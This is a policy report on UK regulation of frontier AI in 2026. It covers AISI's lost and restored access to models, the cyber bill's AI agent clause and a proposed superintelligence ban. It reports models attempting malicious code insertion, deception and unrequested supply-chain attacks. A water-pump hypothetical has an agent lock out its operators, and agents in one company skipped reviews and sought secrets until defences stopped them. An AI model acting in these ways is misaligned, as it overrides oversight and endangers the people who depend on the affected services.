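The ICO went no further in public than its August statement about supervisory contact with AI developers.

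The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cyber security, published interim advice on 20 August for organisations that build or operate AI agents. It recommended isolated environments, human oversight and tightly controlled access, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. MLex's *Growing agentic AI risks prompt UK cyber agency warning* (2026) adds that organisations should monitor their agents and keep the ability to shut them down.

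The advice is not binding, and the NCSC intends to replace it with formal guidance. A court could still treat it as evidence of what a careful operator would do, which might help the Bristol retailer's negligence claim. Members of the Lords later tried to use the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to give ministers a shutdown power, but the government rejected the idea, according to Mondaq (2026).

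## September and October 2026: British testers lose and regain access to American models

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released the successor to Mythos 5, which had tried to get malicious code into a real software project during AISI's test five weeks earlier. AISI had not tested the new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1 has extra safeguards and is on general sale. Claude Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards on biology and hacking, and only vetted people and organisations can use it directly.

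### The reports in September

The Financial Times reported in the second week of September that Anthropic had not given Mythos 5.1 to AISI. Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language account of the article, quotes a British government source who said national security officials were worried that AISI would stop receiving the most advanced models. Some officials suspected that Washington had asked Anthropic to leave AISI out, but had no confirmation. In August, before Mythos 5.1 came out, the Cabinet Office had ordered an urgent assessment of the risk of losing access.

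According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time AISI had been left out of testing an Anthropic model before release. This is true only of recent models, because in 2024 Politico named Anthropic among the companies not yet sharing their models.

Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, acknowledged the lack of access in a letter to a parliamentary committee. AISI wrote that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1, The Indian Express reports. De Zoete added that AISI still received some of the world's most capable models early and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

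On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cyber security. A senior American official said the aim was to secure US systems before partners saw the models, and called this "our policy with every new frontier model" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

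AISI's recent work is hard to reconcile with that remark. AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra only weeks before. It had also tested Mythos 5 while Anthropic was restricting that model to selected American organisations, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Either American officials had reviewed those models first and then let AISI see them, or the policy was newer than the official suggested.

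Andy Burnham had met President Trump in New York two days before the Politico report and had used the trip to argue that AISI should play a leading role in AI safety worldwide. An unnamed British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. In a public statement reproduced in Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, the government said that AISI "continues to work closely" with the US government and both companies, but it did not mention the request.

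### The announcement of 12 October

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed its request that AI developers not share models. Developers could again give AISI early access without angering the administration, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*.

Narayan made his announcement the next day in a speech at Imperial College London. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) says AISI was "now conducting rigorous evaluations" of the latest models, following work with developers and the US government. In the speech, Narayan named Google's Gemini 4 Argon as one of these models.

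The September request reportedly went to OpenAI and Anthropic, not to Google, so Google's Gemini 4 Argon is poor evidence that the request had ended. Narayan told reporters he was "very confident" that AISI would be able to test the latest generation of models, but he also said that a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

Narayan said Britain had worked with the United States "to retain access", as quoted in NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. Yet he also credited a recent AI summit with King Charles for a breakthrough, which would have been unnecessary if nothing had been at risk. The public record is as follows:

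| Claim | Who made it | What the British government said on the record |
|---|---|---|
| AISI did not test Mythos 5.1 before release | Financial Times | AISI's director acknowledged it |
| The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models | Politico; an unnamed British official | Its statement neither confirmed nor denied this |
| AISI had lost access to frontier models more widely | Some press reports | Ministers never confirmed it |
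| Washington reversed its request | The Telegraph | Narayan spoke of retaining access |
| AISI is testing the latest models | Narayan | Confirmed, with Gemini 4 Argon as the named example |

Some coverage overstated the loss. AISI never stopped its work altogether, but Infosecurity Magazine wrote that it had "resumed" its work, and that the Trump administration had blocked such models for all testing bodies outside the United States. The EU's cyber security agency began testing the older Mythos 5 in September, after months of talks.

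### What AISI has tested since

AISI published new results on GPT-6 Astra on 28 September, four days after the Politico report. In simulations, the model carried out supply-chain attacks that nobody had asked for more often than earlier OpenAI models did. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people will install. On 1 October, AISI described changes to the security of its own evaluations after the July incident, and the work still to do.

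AISI was testing Gemini 4 Argon by 12 October. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on independent external testing and another on outside tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

The terms are still voluntary. Neither the Cabinet Office's announcement nor the reports of Narayan's speech describe a written agreement with Washington, a minimum testing period or a right for testers to get a version of a model without safeguards.

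### What American law can override

Anthropic broke no known British legal duty by withholding Mythos 5.1, because AISI's access depends on voluntary agreements. AISI had no enforceable right to the model unless an unpublished contract gave it one.

Even a binding contract might not have secured the British testers' access. English courts will not normally enforce a promise if keeping it would be illegal in the country where it must be kept, so a valid American ban on sharing the model from California would probably have excused Anthropic.

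The US government had shown in June that it could impose such a ban. On 12 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter placing export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The ban covered every foreign national, including those who worked for American AI companies. Anthropic abruptly switched both models off for all users, according to LB.ua's *Влада США дозволила Anthropic надати доступ до потужної ШІ-моделі Mythos 5* (2026). Two weeks later Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to some "trusted partners", and more than 100 companies and institutions gained access, as CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to some US companies* reports. Wilfully breaking American export controls carries a maximum sentence of 20 years.

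OpenAI postponed the full launch of GPT-5.6 that month, although no order had been published. It instead gave the model to a small group of vetted partners, whose details it passed to the government. The administration had asked OpenAI to limit the release, partly because the model had "Mythos-like" abilities, a source told Axios for *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

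The September request resembles the one to OpenAI. The Office of the National Cyber Director cannot impose export controls, so on the published facts both companies were free to refuse. But they would have known that the Commerce Department could respond to a refusal with an order.

Anthropic may have had less choice about sharing Mythos 5.1 with AISI. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* says that the US government lifted the controls on Fable 5 in July, but does not say the same of Mythos 5. If controls still covered the Mythos models in September, Anthropic would have needed permission to share Mythos 5.1 with AISI. Anthropic said only that it was coordinating with the US government to expand access at home and abroad as quickly as possible.

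Another possible explanation involves no American pressure. After the summer's incidents, Anthropic paused some outside tests of its models' hacking abilities. AISI would have been an obvious tester to leave out, because it had run one of the tests that went wrong. But this pause would not explain why every organisation outside the United States went without the model.

### Whether a British power would have changed the outcome

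If Parliament had already given AISI a right to demand frontier models before release, the wording of the Act would have determined whether that right covered Mythos 5.1. A duty that applied only to models offered in Britain would not have covered it, because Anthropic was not offering it to anyone there.

A duty that covered the underlying model would have had more effect, since Anthropic was selling the same model under the name Fable 5.1. Ministers could have barred Fable from the British market until AISI had tested the version with looser safeguards. (AISI could presumably use Fable like any other customer, but the safeguards would have hidden much of what the model could do.) Anthropic would then have had to choose between disappointing the White House and losing its British sales of Fable. If Washington had issued a formal order, Anthropic could not have obeyed both governments and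 would almost certainly have left the British market. Much of the harm would have fallen on British customers, as it did when Fable disappeared in June.

Ministers could also have acted against Anthropic's British office by fining the local subsidiary, but its staff probably do not control the model or decide who receives it. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons business committee, had a similar problem when he asked for the full text of a report by the evaluator METR on how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The published version had passages blacked out, and Anthropic refused to provide them because they could help other developers. On 4 December, Byrne (2026) wrote to the company's head of UK and Ireland to ask for a confidential copy by 11 December. A select committee can order people in Britain to produce papers, but it has no practical means of seizing a document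 held in San Francisco.

Sending AISI's staff to California would not have avoided an American ban. US export rules can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country, and the June order covered foreign nationals wherever they worked.

The Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980 lets ministers forbid businesses operating in the UK from obeying foreign measures that threaten British trading interests. This power covers only measures that apply outside the foreign country's own territory. The Act could not make an American company release a model from a server in America.

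A British power to require access to models would have been most useful if the White House had made only a request. Anthropic could have replied that British law required it to share the model, and the White House would have had to back down or issue an order against a close ally. The power would also work better on Google DeepMind, which is based in London, but that is the developer whose cooperation AISI seems least likely to lose.

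### Whether AISI needs a law or better relations

Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, thinks the episode exposed a basic flaw in the voluntary system. He wrote that an institute that relies on companies to volunteer their models "has no teeth", and that governments should make independent safety tests compulsory. His argument is strong when a company prefers not to take part, but weaker when a foreign government forbids it to. An American testing law would avoid that difficulty, though it need not give AISI any role.

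Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called Anthropic's decision a "worrying precedent" and said that AISI has more capacity overall than its American counterpart. If so, American officials reviewing models alone may miss dangers that AISI would find, which is a reason to involve AISI, whether by law or by agreement.

Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, doubts that access will last. He wrote that any British AI strategy that relies on AISI beyond the next two years "is unserious". In his view, Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, and may see a British-led network of testers as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. A British law demanding access could confirm that suspicion. The American lawyer Preston Byrne blamed Britain's regulation of online speech, and suggested that Britain might get American software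 sooner if it regulated speech less. The US official who spoke to Politico cited the security of American systems as the reason.

De Zoete and Narayan have both emphasised relationships. De Zoete told MPs that AISI's "trusted relationships" let it test models that represent jumps in capability across the industry. Narayan's approach got a result quickly and without legislation, with his announcement coming 18 days after the Politico report. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reports that The Telegraph attributed the reversal to his lobbying. But American policy was shifting at the same time. On 9 October Trump's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, so the US government may have become more willing to cooperate for its own reasons.

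Narayan has not ruled out a law for diplomatic reasons. The day before the Politico report, he told Byrne's committee that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026). On 12 October he promised to "legislate wherever necessary".

Companies have a reason to cooperate with AISI because its skilled testers can find faults before customers do. In April, AISI found that an early version of Mythos was the first model to complete its 32-step simulated attack on a network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. AISI had also caught the model before Mythos 5.1 deceiving real people, but it still did not get access to Mythos 5.1. Anthropic later reported that Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of Anthropic's simulated runs, down from roughly 80% for Mythos 5. AISI had no chance to check that improvement before the model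 went to its first users.

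## Autumn 2026: AI agents enter the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

On the day Narayan announced that AISI was testing the latest models, the government said it would consider using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to protect hospitals, utilities and other essential services from AI agents. Ministers had introduced the bill eleven months earlier to update Britain's cyber security rules, and it contained nothing specific on AI. They tabled a clause on agents on 19 October 2026, and the Lords agreed to it a week later.

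### The rules since 2018

The bill amends the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 (the NIS Regulations). A network and information system is, roughly, a computer system and the data on it. The term includes the industrial controls that open valves and start pumps.

Most of the duties fall on operators of essential services. A minister told the Lords in July that these operators work in energy, health, transport, drinking water and digital infrastructure, according to Westminster Brief. A water company qualifies if it supplies at least 200,000 people. The regulations also apply to online marketplaces, search engines and cloud computing services, except small ones.

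Each organisation must take appropriate and proportionate measures to secure the systems its service depends on and to limit the damage from incidents. It has 72 hours to report an incident that significantly affects the service. Twelve regulators enforce these duties, each in its own field. For example, the Drinking Water Inspectorate covers water companies in England, and the ICO covers digital services. A regulator can carry out an inspection itself, send someone else, or require the organisation to appoint an inspector the regulator approves.

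### What the bill adds

The version that ministers introduced in November 2025, UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025), would make these main changes:

| Subject | 2018 regulations | The bill |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres | Not covered as such | Covered from 1 megawatt of IT capacity, or 10 megawatts if a company uses the centre only for itself |
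| Managed service providers, which run other organisations' IT | Not covered | Medium-sized and large ones covered |
| Critical suppliers | Not covered | Regulators can designate them individually |
| Reporting a serious incident | Within 72 hours | First notice within 24 hours and a fuller one within 72, both copied to the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) |
| Highest fine | £17 million | £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher; £10 million or 2% for lesser breaches |
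| National security | No power to give directions | Ministers can order a regulated organisation to act, with fines of up to £17 million or 10% of worldwide turnover |

The new rules apply to foreign companies that provide the relevant services in the UK, according to Travers Smith's *The UK's new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*.

The bill leaves out much of the economy. The two best-known recent cyber attacks in Britain stopped Marks & Spencer from taking online orders for weeks and closed Jaguar Land Rover's factories for more than a month, as the businessman Jack Miller wrote for LBC (Miller, in *Cyber security*). Neither shops nor car factories are on the bill's list of essential services. Ministers could add them later, because the bill lets them add activities by regulation if those activities are essential to the economy or daily life. They might also add the supply of frontier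 AI if they were convinced that it had become essential.

In the summer the government also proposed a new power over suppliers it considers a security risk, set out in UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026). Ministers could order an organisation that provides an essential service to stop using a vendor's product, or to remove, disable or modify it, but only if they considered the order necessary for national security and proportionate. The vendor could be based anywhere. Ministers would normally have to consult it first, but the order would bind the customer. For example, a water company might have to remove an AI model from its control room, while the model's developer would have no duty to do anything.

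Lord Holmes, the peer behind the failed AI bill of 2025, objected that ministers could also make companies submit technology contracts for security clearance before signing them. According to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*, the culture department took over the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill after Burnham closed the department that wrote it, and proposed 64 government amendments.

### Attempts to add AI, February to September

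Ben Spencer, from the Conservative front bench, made the first attempt in committee on 5 February. He proposed that organisations deciding whether to report an incident should consider whether a machine-learning system had failed in a way not seen before in their sector. This would have included failures caught before they did any harm (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 15*, 2026). The proposal did not get into the bill.

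Alex Sobel, a Labour MP from Leeds, wanted ministers to be able to shut down data centres and AI systems in an emergency. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems* reports that 11 MPs backed the plan, including the left-wing Labour MP John McDonnell and the Conservative former science minister George Freeman. The campaign group ControlAI also supported it. Data centres would have had to install shutdown equipment and rehearse using it. Ministers would have had to give operators as much notice as possible, and operators could have challenged the decision in the High Court. UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), which set out the plan, also provided for reports on the causes of such emergencies, possibly including systems that "escape human oversight".

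A British off switch would work only on computers in Britain. If the water company's agent runs on servers in Oregon, closing a data centre in Slough would not stop it. Andrea Miotti of ControlAI was instead thinking of somebody using British data centres to launch cyber attacks, or building a superintelligent system in Britain. The power might help in those cases, though ministers would need to know what was running in the data centre. The bill's national security directions would overlap with Sobel's plan, since ministers could direct data centres, but the directions would not require anybody to install and rehearse a shutdown mechanism beforehand.

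The government did not endorse the amendment, and the Commons passed the bill on 16 June without it. MPs did vote that day on a strategy to reduce reliance on foreign technology, and rejected it by 255 votes to 77 (Vaz (2026), in *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*).

By the time the Lords began detailed work in September, agents had attacked real organisations during the summer's tests, and peers proposed much more on AI. Most of the proposals are in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026):

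- Baroness Kidron wanted to add "an AI product or service" to the regulated digital services, partly to find out whether ministers thought that existing categories already covered large language models.
- Lord Tarassenko wanted digital services that rely on AI to take account of guidance from AISI as well as from the data protection regulator.
- Kidron, with Liberal Democrat and Conservative support, proposed "red lines" that no regulated AI product could be capable of crossing. AISI would have had to approve each product before its release in the UK.
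- Baroness Harding, a Conservative, wanted regulated organisations to report near misses within 72 hours.

A further proposal would have given AISI powers over standards, inspection and enforcement. Lord Clement-Jones, for the Liberal Democrats, revived the shutdown power and called it a "vital safety net", according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*.

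The red lines would have made AISI a licensing authority, which went further than anything the government had promised on frontier AI. One red line was "substantially accelerating" sophisticated attacks on critical infrastructure. Any model good enough to find and fix security holes for the NHS could probably also speed up an attack on it, so AISI might have had to refuse to license models that defenders needed. The amendment also required proof that a product could not cross the red lines, which no test can provide. A duty to reduce the risk below a stated level would have been more workable.

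Kidron's amendment on AI products was more modest, and it raised the fair question of whether the 2018 regulations already apply to frontier developers. The regulations define cloud computing broadly, as access to a shared and scalable pool of computing resources, and a developer that sells access to a model on its own servers arguably offers that. If so, some frontier developers already have duties to secure their systems and report incidents. The bill could have settled the question by expressly stating whether they are covered.

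In early September the government refused to bring AI vendors into scope. It also did not accept the proposals on AISI's powers or the shutdown clause. The Lords held this stage in Grand Committee, where an amendment passes only if nobody objects, so a minister's refusal was enough to block it. The refusal was consistent with the government's position in July, when the minister said "we regulate only where we must" and described the NIS rules as a targeted security measure.

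### The government changes course in October

Five weeks later the government partly reversed its position. In its statement of 12 October, the Cabinet Office said it would explore stronger rules, through the bill and the wider NIS regime, on "AI loss of control risk, where autonomous AI systems evade human oversight". The government would also look at how organisations could identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses. The NCSC and AISI were already working on how the state should respond to AI agent incidents, which might spread faster and more widely than the emergencies governments usually plan for. The government would also support AI verification, meaning ways to check developers' claims about how they built and tested their systems, with details to follow in the coming months.

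None of this imposed a duty on anyone. The statement promised to work out the details with parliamentarians, technical experts and the operators who would have to apply them.

Ministers tabled the new clause seven days later. It applies when a network and information system has been compromised and the cause may be a loss of oversight or control of an AI agent. The word "may" lets investigators start asking questions before they know the cause. This is important because the first signs of a rogue agent will often look like a break-in or an ordinary fault, and only the operator or the developer holds the logs that would show the difference.

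Much of the rest depends on regulations, which will define the central terms. A narrow definition of "AI agent" might cover only systems that plan their own steps, while a broad one could include a scheduling program that has used machine learning for a decade. "Loss of oversight" could mean that a human tried to stop the agent and failed, or only that nobody was watching. The clause provides for powers to inspect, test and impose penalties. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says the clause is meant to help understand how AI incidents happen and prevent repeats, and that the government will consult industry on the secondary legislation.

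Unlike AISI's voluntary testing, these powers depend on a security compromise, so they give nobody access to a model just because its developer is about to release it. But an investigation could establish what an agent did inside a real company with real permissions, which voluntary testing often cannot.

Alongside the clause, the government committed to limit the sharing of information abroad to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and its Five Eyes allies (the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). A cross-party group of peers had wanted to stop regulators from sending information to countries that cannot guarantee a fair trial. An incident report may describe a flaw that still exists in other companies' systems, so both operators and developers have reason to care who reads it.

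### Whether a foreign developer can be a critical supplier

Smith warned in UnHerd, two days before the Lords agreed to the clause, that an AI model used by an energy company or data centre could come within the bill as a critical supplier, and so could its developer. Other accounts describe the bill as regulating only the organisations that use AI. Smith is right that a developer could be covered, but the conditions are narrower than the article implies.

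Clause 12 of the bill lets a regulator designate a supplier if all of these are true:

1. The supplier provides goods or services directly to an operator of an essential service, or to a regulated digital or managed service provider.
2. It relies on network and information systems to do so.
3. An incident affecting those systems could disrupt the customer's service.
4. The disruption would probably have a significant impact on the economy or on daily life in some part of the UK.

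A regulator can designate a supplier that is small or established outside Britain. Narayan told MPs in February that the provisions on critical suppliers were there partly to catch smaller companies (Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Fourth sitting) Debate* (2026)). So a regulator could designate a Californian developer that sells a water company direct access to a model on the developer's own servers, provided the water supply depended on it. The third condition would not be met if the water company used the model only to draft letters to customers.

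The word "directly" excludes many other cases. Suppose the water company buys its agent from a software firm in Reading, which in turn pays the Californian developer for the underlying model. The regulator could designate the software firm but not, on the strength of that contract, the developer. (If the software firm were itself a regulated managed service provider, the developer would be supplying a regulated organisation directly, and the regulator could reach it that way.)

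Smith also mentions models built on open weights, which anyone can download and run. The claim is weak for these models because, once the water company has copied the weights to its own machines, it no longer depends on the developer's systems, so the second condition would be hard to meet. The model itself cannot be a critical supplier, because only a person or an organisation can be one.

The third condition concerns incidents affecting the supplier's systems, such as an outage or a hack. Parliament designed this part of the bill for suppliers that stop working, but an agent may do more damage if it keeps running. If the model makes a terrible decision while the developer's servers are working normally, it is debatable whether any incident has affected those systems.

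The government plans to set most of critical suppliers' duties in secondary legislation, so designation alone would not determine what a developer must do. Harding's amendment lists incident-reporting duties for operators, data centres, digital services and managed service providers, but none for critical suppliers.

Lord Ravensdale, an independent peer, wanted regulators to designate only suppliers whose failure would threaten the wider economy or several services at once. One operator's reliance on a company would not have been enough. The regime would have focused on the handful of developers that many utilities use. It would have left out a specialist firm whose agent runs the pumps for one large city, however much the city depended on it.

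### An agent shuts down the pumps

A water company that supplies 600,000 people in Kent buys an agent directly from the Californian developer to run its pumps when electricity is cheapest. One night the agent misreads a pressure sensor and concludes that a main has burst. It disconnects a pumping station from the control network and changes the passwords, apparently to stop anyone from reversing a step it considers necessary. By morning 40,000 homes have no water, and the supply takes another nine hours to return.

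The company must report the outage, because the NIS rules cover events that harm a system's operation whether or not a hacker caused them, and nine hours without water for 40,000 homes is very likely to count as significant. Under the bill, the company would have to send a first notice within 24 hours of becoming aware of the incident and a fuller one within 72 hours.

The regulator would then ask whether the company had taken proportionate precautions. It would ask why the agent could change passwords, whether a person had to approve a disconnection, and whether anyone had tested how the agent responded to a faulty sensor. The company could not avoid these questions by blaming the developer. For a company with a turnover of £500 million, the maximum fine for a serious failure would be £20 million, compared with £17 million today.

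The October clause would probably also apply once ministers have made the regulations, because the agent compromised a control system and locked out its operators, which is a clear loss of control. The company might have to hand over the agent's logs and instructions and let investigators examine the system.

The developer's duties depend on decisions not yet made. If the regulator had designated the developer as a critical supplier, it would have whatever duties the later regulations impose. Without a designation, its main obligations would come from its contract with the water company. Regulations under the new clause could still apply to it. Smith reads the clause as allowing the government to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms and make them test their models. A demand sent to California would be as hard to enforce as any other British order sent there, though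 a developer that sells to British utilities would have reason to answer it.

The London testing firm checked the agent before the water company installed it, and missed the problem with the sensor. It has no NIS duties for that work, because a single test is not ongoing management of a customer's IT, but it may be liable to the water company under their contract. If it also monitored the agent round the clock through a connection to the control network, it might count as a managed service provider, at least if it had grown beyond a small business. Clement-Jones proposed to exclude advisers who have no privileged access to a customer's systems, which would have helped firms that only test and report.

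The case might also bring the London firm work. The regulator could appoint it to inspect the water company, or approve it for the company to hire. Under the proposed orders about risky vendors, ministers could require an organisation to appoint a "skilled person" to help it comply, and would have to approve the appointment in writing. None of these roles would entitle the firm to examine the model before the next utility buys it.

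Suppose that an engineer in the control room noticed the disconnection within four minutes and reversed it before the pressure dropped. No customer lost water, so the company would probably not have to report anything. A data centre might have to report a similar near miss, because the bill's definition of a data centre incident includes one that "could have had" a significant impact. The Conservative peer Baroness Neville-Jones tried to remove those words.

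### Criticisms and replies

Smith's main complaint was about procedure. The government had introduced the clause at the last stage at which the Lords could make substantial changes, and Smith expected the sitting on Monday 26 October to be the only real chance for either House to examine it. This was slightly too pessimistic, because MPs also debated the bill in late November. But MPs had finished their line-by-line work in February, eight months before the clause existed, and a debate on changes from the Lords is no substitute for taking evidence from witnesses. The government had a reason for being late, since the agents' attacks on real systems happened after the bill had left the Commons. That helps explain why it missed the June debate, but is a weaker reason for waiting until a week before the Lords' decision.

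The more serious objection is that the clause leaves the details to ministers. A company cannot tell from the clause whether its software is an AI agent, or what it will have to do if so. In July, the Lords committee that examines ministers' powers had already criticised the bill for letting ministers amend parts of the future Act by regulation. Ministers say they will consult before making the AI regulations. Consultation should improve the regulations, and definitions are easier to update in regulations than in an Act, but Parliament will still have little influence over the text once ministers present it.

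In the November debate, Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked the minister for an example of what the clause would cover. According to Miller, he said he might have to write to her. This may show only that he was unprepared, since the water company would have been an easy example. But it did not help the government's claim to know what it was asking for.

Miller points out that a business cannot lose oversight it never had. If a company installs an agent and never checks it, a lawyer could argue that the loss-of-oversight trigger does not apply. The alternative trigger, loss of control, may cover some of these cases. The regulations could cover the rest by treating a failure to monitor as a loss of oversight. Otherwise, companies that monitor their agents could face more scrutiny than companies that do not.

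Miller describes near misses that HelmGuard, Miller's own company, found when it began monitoring its agents. The agents had changed colleagues' code, skipped required reviews and brought in unapproved software. One tried to fetch secrets from live systems until the company's defences stopped it. These actions happened 50 to 100 steps into a task, where nobody would normally look. Under the bill, companies can choose whether to report such events.

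Harding's amendment would have made reports compulsory and protected organisations from any extra duty or liability merely for reporting. That protection is sensible, because a company that expects to be punished for what it finds has a reason not to look. But the amendment would also have required organisations to report every "cyber threat", defined as any potential event that could harm somebody's systems. Taken literally, that could have required a hospital trust to report every phishing email it received. A duty limited to agents that had bypassed a safeguard would have produced fewer, more useful reports. The government has not ruled out such a duty. So far it has promised, on 12 October, to look at how organisations can identify and report near misses.

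The last criticism is that the bill puts most of the burden on the organisations that use AI and very little on those that build it. Stuart Harvey, who runs a data company, told ITPro that frontier developers should have to meet documented standards before deploying a system, and that the UK should not need their permission to inspect it (*AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*). Ministers reply that the NIS rules exist to protect essential services and should stay precise. That reply has some merit, because the water company decides what its agent may access, and no developer can choose the right permissions for every pumping station. But the company cannot see how the developer trained the model, and it learns only of failures on its own site. The developer may have seen the same failure at other utilities, and the 2018 regulations do not clearly oblige it to warn the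 company.

### Where the bill stands in December 2026

The bill is not yet law. Its main stages have been:

| Stage | Date |
|---|---|
| Introduced in the Commons | 12 November 2025 |
| Commons second reading | 6 January 2026 |
| Commons committee | February 2026 |
| Commons report stage and third reading | 16 June 2026 |
| Lords second reading | 14 July 2026 |
| Lords Grand Committee | From 1 September 2026 |
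| Lords agree to the AI agent clause | 26 October 2026 |
| Commons debate after the Lords stages | Late November 2026 |

The dates up to September come from UK Parliament's official record, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. The Commons carried the bill over when the session changed in May.

At the start of December the bill was in its final exchanges between the two Houses. On 30 November, just after a major AI-assisted attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which the bill does not cover, the Prime Minister's Office promised the amendment on reviewing whether the rules should cover government services. ITPro, reporting on Burnham's evidence to senior MPs that week, still called the bill "upcoming".

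After Royal Assent, most of the new duties will not apply until ministers bring them into force, and the clause on AI agents also needs a consultation and definitions. Until then, the 2018 regulations apply. If the agent in Kent cut off the water tomorrow, the company would have 72 hours to report the incident and the regulator could fine the company up to £17 million. Investigators could not use the new clause to demand anything from the developer.

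## September to December 2026: Parliament asks for a frontier AI law

While peers were trying to cover AI in a cyber security bill, other parliamentarians asked for separate AI laws. On 8 September Alex Sobel, the Labour MP behind the plan for an emergency shutdown power, introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. On 14 September the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which Sobel chairs, called for a general AI Act and a new regulator. In November the Commons business committee proposed a law on high-risk models. All three proposals would put legal duties on the companies that build AI, which the cyber bill mostly does not do.

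### The bill to ban superintelligence

The campaign group ControlAI drafted and published an *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* with support from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. "Superintelligence" usually means AI that far surpasses people at almost every mental task, but the bill defines a superintelligent system as one that can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom because it can overpower, bypass or otherwise defeat the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Sobel's version uses almost the same words, judging by the definition that Mondaq quotes.

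A definition of this kind does not go out of date when developers find a cheaper way to train models. Its drawback is that nobody can be sure what a system could do to the state until somebody has built it. Most of the draft's detailed rules therefore concern what it calls precursors:

| Precursor | What the draft names | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | Computing power for AI | Suppliers designated by the home secretary must record who uses it, how much they use and, as far as the supplier knows, what for |
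| Skills | Hacking, manipulating people into serious harm, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology, all with little human direction | Developers must take precautions against material improvements, such as filtering training data |
| Accelerants | AI systems that do much of the work of AI research without a person approving each main stage | Banned |

It would be a crime to deliberately develop a superintelligent system, to work with reckless disregard for the risk of developing one, or to deploy or operate one. An individual could go to prison for life. A company could be fined £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and the court would normally have to order the model's weights destroyed.

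Automated AI research would carry the same penalties, even if no superintelligence resulted. The ban might affect current work, because AI companies already use AI to help build their next models. Before letting an agent design and run experiments, a researcher at Google DeepMind in London would need to know whether a human had approved each main stage.

Under the draft, work designed to materially improve one of the four skills counts as helping to develop superintelligence. If a company trained a model to break into practice networks without human help, so that hospitals could find weak points in their own networks, its directors could face the same charge as somebody trying to build a superintelligence. The benefit to hospitals would not be a defence. AISI might have a similar problem, because it asks to fine-tune models to find out how dangerous they could become. The draft binds the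 Crown and has no express exemption for safety tests.

Under the bill, the home secretary could send inspectors to a company that has monitoring duties or that the home secretary reasonably suspects of an offence. The inspectors could require the company to let them test its AI system, and could forbid the company to watch or record the test. AISI can only ask developers for that kind of secrecy. If one of a company's models was approaching a level of skill that threatened national security, the home secretary could also order the company to stop an activity for up to six months at a time, even if the company had broken no rule.

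On the day the bill was introduced, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that the government would not support the ban but was "exploring" narrower measures on national security risks. The bill has still had a fair amount of support in Parliament. More than 70 MPs and peers urged Burnham to back a ban and seek an international agreement, according to *AI regulation is becoming a question of national security* (The Jakarta Post, 2026). The newspaper argued that once governments treat a subject as a matter of security, they accept higher economic costs and find voluntary promises less persuasive.

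The Commons listed the bill for second reading on Friday 13 November. It is unclear whether MPs reached it that day. On Fridays a private member's bill usually gets a debate only if the bills ahead of it finish in time, and otherwise a single MP can block it by objecting. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* had described the bill as unlikely to get much further without government backing. Burnham's announcements at the end of the month did not include a ban.

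### The human rights committee's proposals

The Joint Committee on Human Rights was more concerned with AI systems that already profile prisoners, flag workers for disciplinary action and scan faces in public than with systems that might defeat an army. It began its inquiry in July 2025, received more than 70 written submissions and held ten evidence sessions. It concluded in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that developers had "far too much freedom" to pass liability on to deployers, who often have fewer resources and are less able to prevent harm.

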